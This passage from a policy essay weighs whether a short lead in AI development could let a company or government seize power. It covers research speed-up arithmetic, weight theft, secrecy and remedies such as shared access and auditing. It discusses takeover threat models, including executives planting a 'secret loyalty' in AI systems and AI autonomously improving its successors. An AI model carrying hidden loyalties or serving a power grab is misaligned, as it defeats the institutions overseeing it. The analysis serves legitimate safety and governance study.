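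Bostrom thought that human leaders often fail to exploit an advantage because they are unsure it is large enough, need other people's cooperation or believe they would lose too much by using it. He expected these restraints to be weaker for a superintelligent AI. Forethought's argument implies that a human leader whose soldiers and officials were machines would also need less cooperation from other people.

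The atomic case is therefore only partly reassuring. It shows that a monopoly of several years need not lead to domination, even when the holder has a very destructive weapon. But a lead in AI might grow by itself, because AI systems could speed up the design of their successors in a way that atomic bombs did not.

Nuclear weapons also make world domination harder now than it was in 1947. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome other states' nuclear deterrents, from a lesser dominance that would leave them intact. To gain a strategic monopoly, a state might have to locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Even with excellent designs, it would probably need years to build and deploy such systems. So a lead of months is a more realistic threat to one country's constitution than to the independence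 of every other nuclear power.

### When three months hold a year of progress

The measured lags describe a period in which the leader and its followers improve at similar speeds. Suppose instead that the leader, *L* months ahead, builds a model that multiplies its research speed by *a*. The follower continues at the ordinary pace until it reaches the same model *L* months later. By then the leader has made

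*G* = *a* × *L*

months of ordinary progress. With a three-month lead and a fourfold speed-up, *G* is a year.

| Speed-up of research | Ordinary progress within a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| Twofold | 6 months |
| Fourfold | 12 months |
| Tenfold | 30 months |

If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, it stays three months behind on the calendar but is now a year of ordinary progress behind in ability. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's lag figures, a year of ordinary progress is about 24 points on Epoch's capabilities index, three times the open-weight gap in May 2026.

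Hendrycks and colleagues use the tenfold case as an illustration, not a forecast. They imagine a population of AI researchers that improves its own successors without human help, and note that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into one year.

Even the fourfold case needs AI to speed up nearly everything a developer does. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

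1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does half the work instantly, research only doubles in speed, because the other half still takes as long as before. For research to go four times as fast, *f* must be at least 75% even if AI is infinitely fast, and about 83% if AI works ten times as fast as people.

Waiting for large training runs to finish is probably the hardest part of AI research to shorten, even for an AI that writes code in seconds. The AI could save time by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models, but Gundlach and colleagues' work on algorithmic progress suggests that important gains may appear only at large scale.

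There is some evidence that AI already helps with AI research. For example, agents sped up the training of Karpathy's nanochat. That model is small enough to train in a few hours, so an agent can try many ideas with little compute and measure each result exactly. Few problems in frontier research are that convenient, and success on nanochat is weak evidence of how much faster a whole company would move.

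The lags are evidence that no developer has yet sped up its work far more than its rivals have. If one developer had worked at four times its rivals' pace for six months, it would have gained 18 months of ordinary progress on them. Instead, open-weight models had fallen only about a month further behind by May 2026, and OpenAI's models soon caught up with Anthropic's at hacking.

This test would miss an acceleration that all the leading developers shared, since none of them would pull ahead. It would also miss one that a developer kept to itself. Distillation may hide part of a gap by passing the leader's gains to followers. So the public record gives little sign that any company has moved out of its rivals' reach, but it doesn't rule out that AI research has sped up.

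### The same weights with a fifth of the chips

Copying the weights gives a rival the leader's ability at once, but the number of copies the rival can run depends on its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. By simple multiplication, that equals the labour of a million researchers. A rival with the same weights and a fifth of the chips could run 2,000 copies, equal to 200,000 researchers.

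A contributor to an online discussion of model theft worked through an example in which a developer has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and enough compute to train a much better successor in four months. That successor can produce a roughly superintelligent model in another four. A rival then obtains the first model's weights, but has only a fifth of the compute. If the time needed is inversely proportional to compute, each step takes the rival 4 × 5 = 20 months.

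| | Leader | Rival with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the first model | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Much better successor | Month 4 | Month 20 |
| Roughly superintelligent model | Month 8 | Month 40 |

The leader and the rival start level, and the leader finishes 32 months ahead. When the leader completes the second step, the rival is only 40% of the way through the first. The developer therefore keeps an advantage even after the theft of its weights ends its exclusive access.

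Real research would not follow this arithmetic exactly. The rival might find a more efficient method, buy more chips or steal the next model too. The leader might gain less than five times as much from five times the compute if many of its copies pursued the same ideas or waited for the same results.

The example was mainly meant to show how uncertainty could drive a race. The leader thinks each of its own steps could take two to eight months, but that the rival's could take five to 80. It can't rule out losing, so it may skip safety work to stay ahead. Without the theft, the rival would have needed about 18 months to build a model like the first one, and the leader could have spent some of that time on safety and negotiation. Another participant replied that a rival unable to inspect the leader's model might fear the worst and race harder. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger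 probably depends on how much each side already knows about the other.

Fewer copies may still be enough to resist a takeover. A legislature checking a president's legal claims, or an auditor looking for a secret loyalty, doesn't need a million artificial researchers, though defenders trying to outbuild someone else's weapons programme might. Copying therefore protects a society better against superior advice and surprise than against a huge research effort. Forethought accepts part of this, warning that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people hold most of the chips needed to get the best results from it.

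### Secrecy about what a developer has

When a developer keeps a model secret, rivals can't see its answers or know that it works. This slows rivals who learn from the leader more than those already developing similar abilities, as OpenAI was in hacking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because they would fear that the public would object, competitors would speed up and they would be forced to shut down. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. If AI progress were four times faster, developers would make three years of progress at the ordinary pace in nine months of secrecy.

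Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for working out whether such a system is safe. He also thinks the company would tell the White House, even if its leaders had bad intentions. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved would more likely treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

He used to think that openness was the greater danger because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind partly because he now believes that they will race anyway and that the Chinese government will probably find out regardless of what the American public is told. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Stalin knew more about the project than Congress, which had been kept in the dark.

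If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy would work worst against foreign intelligence agencies and best against a country's own legislators, judges and voters, who would have to stop a coup at home. A copy stolen by a foreign government would be little help to them.

A developer can also reveal a capability without letting anyone else use it. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the proofs but could not run the model or find out what else it could do. Publishing showed rivals what level of mathematics was possible, but OpenAI kept exclusive access to the model.

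The papers also show what a company loses by keeping its work completely secret. It gains prestige, staff and investment by showing what it has built, and revenue only by selling it. Executives planning a takeover might accept those losses, but they would have to explain to employees and investors why the company's best work stayed hidden, which would be easier if most of the work were automated.

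Kokotajlo proposes that developers publish their best internal test results once a model passes agreed thresholds, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. Developers would also publish their reasons for thinking the system is safe and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he would still keep the weights from terrorists.

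### The case that no company can stay ahead

Legal scholars disagree about whether one company will come to dominate the AI industry. A natural monopoly, such as a local water network, is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI looks a little like one because training a model is expensive but answering another question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this resemblance is misleading.

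One argument against the value of a short lead is that followers can match the leader about six months later at a fraction of the cost. By one estimate, the cost of training to a given level halves every eight months. Ability also grows slowly with compute, following a power law. If ability were proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, for example, a tenth of the compute would still give 79% of the ability. A follower could then offer something nearly as good for far less money.

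Goldstein and Salib add that a large customer base no longer gives the leader a growing advantage. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so they depend less on user data. Training costs are also modest compared with sales. Goldstein and Salib cite roughly $1 billion to train a leading model, against the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025.

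Catching up may cost more than they suggest. If training costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion run would still cost about $595 million six months later. Any further saving has to come from accepting a weaker model, training on the leading model's answers or not counting the cost of earlier research. Their main example, the roughly $5 million run for DeepSeek's V3, excludes research costs, as they acknowledge.

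Still, the record since 2025 supports them against Forethought's first step, because rising costs have not left one company alone at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the lead, and Moonshot has come within months of them with far fewer chips. If one project does pull far ahead, a sudden acceleration of research or a government merger seems a more likely cause than the cost of training.

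But a competitive market can still leave room for a coup. Competitors who catch up after six months can prevent the years of high prices that a monopolist needs to profit from its position, but they may be too late to stop a coup, which needs only one opportunity. Goldstein and Salib also study models that companies sell, while the coup scenario concerns models that companies keep for themselves. Even in the competitive future Goldstein and Salib describe, AI companies are "immensely powerful" despite having thin profit margins and no monopoly power.

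### When spread is the greater danger

Replication reduces the leader's power by giving its abilities to others, who may include terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. With limited expertise, its members killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with expert help from AI might make something far worse, such as an engineered virus.

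The value of wide access depends on whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. A virus can spread around the world before anyone has developed a vaccine. Power and water companies often run old software that they can't easily update, so an attacker may find a flaw years before they repair it. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defence spread freely and restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider the cases in between debatable.

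*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes letting one country hold the most powerful AI. It argues against a secret government project to win such a monopoly, because rivals could see the project's data centres from satellites and would not wait to be dominated. It predicts a stand-off called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power knows that the others will sabotage any project that threatens them. This sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

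Such a stand-off might prevent a decisive strategic advantage, provided rivals noticed the project in time. If a year or more of progress happened in three months, rivals would have very little time to notice, decide and act. The threat would also do less to prevent a coup inside the leading country, because a foreign government might not learn of the plot or might see no reason to stop it.

Forethought worries mostly about the people who already control a leading AI project, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about people who could never build one. Either fear can be justified, depending on the ability. Help with designing a virus is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and wide access would do little to protect the victims. Political advice is most dangerous when only one side has it. Hacking falls between the two, because attackers and the people who repair flaws can use the same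 ability to find them.

### Remedies for concentration and misuse

The proposed remedies act on the two dangers differently, and most reduce one at some cost to the other.

| Remedy | Concentration of power | Misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access for several independent institutions | Falls, if they also get enough compute | Rises a little, since each new user could leak or abuse it |
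| Open weights | Falls, though those with the most chips keep an advantage | Rises most, and nobody can reverse the release |
| Strong security | Can rise, because the developer stays ahead for longer | Falls, because thieves can't get the model |
| Government control | Moves from companies to the state, and rises if one office controls the only project | Falls outside the government |

Forethought prefers shared access, and who gets it would depend on the ability. The public would get help with strategy and ordinary intellectual work wherever possible. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, and several parties would monitor their use. Employees and outside auditors would share the best AI research abilities, so that they would have the means to find any secret loyalty an executive built into an AI system. Few people would have access to weapons design, and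 several government bodies would oversee it.

Which institutions get access matters as much as how many do. The partners Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview could repair their software, but it was not their job to act as a check on a government or a chief executive. Forethought's list of institutions that should have access to sensitive abilities includes legislators from every major party, auditors, and government-run safety institutes. Forethought also suggests that when a developer can't share an ability, these institutions should at least see the records of how the developer's leaders use it.

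Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights signed by many companies, argues that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It accepts that developers can't control released weights, but says defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they would gain from the policy the letter supports.

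The signatories also include OpenAI and Google, which keep their own strongest models closed. Open weights in this form shorten a lead to a few months, and the leader keeps its advantage during those months. Publishing the best model on the day it was finished would remove more of that advantage, but would also give everyone its hacking and biological abilities before defenders could prepare.

Strong security protects against a coup only if it also constrains the chief executive, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Forethought also wants developers to store a hash of the weights in several places immediately after training, which would expose a secret loyalty that someone added later.

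Government control has a similar weakness. A state can keep a dangerous model from criminals and, unlike a company, it answers to courts and voters. But a single national project would put the most powerful AI within reach of whoever controlled the executive, and no rival developer could check its systems. Forethought therefore advises against merging projects unless other risks make it necessary. If a government does merge them, Forethought recommends that legislative committees and courts oversee the result and that several companies supply the military's AI.

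Shared access under monitoring seems the best of these for abilities too dangerous to publish. It can reach institutions able to resist a takeover without reaching every criminal. It needs guaranteed compute and an early start, because a three-month delay in receiving a model could leave those institutions a year of progress behind.

Forethought argues that even removable safeguards, such as sharing, could prevent some attempts to seize power, because many people would take power only if an easy opportunity arose. A leader intent on seizing power could still stop sharing, but safeguards written into contracts and laws are harder to remove because other people can insist on them. Developers and governments have more reason to accept such limits while nobody knows who will hold the lead.
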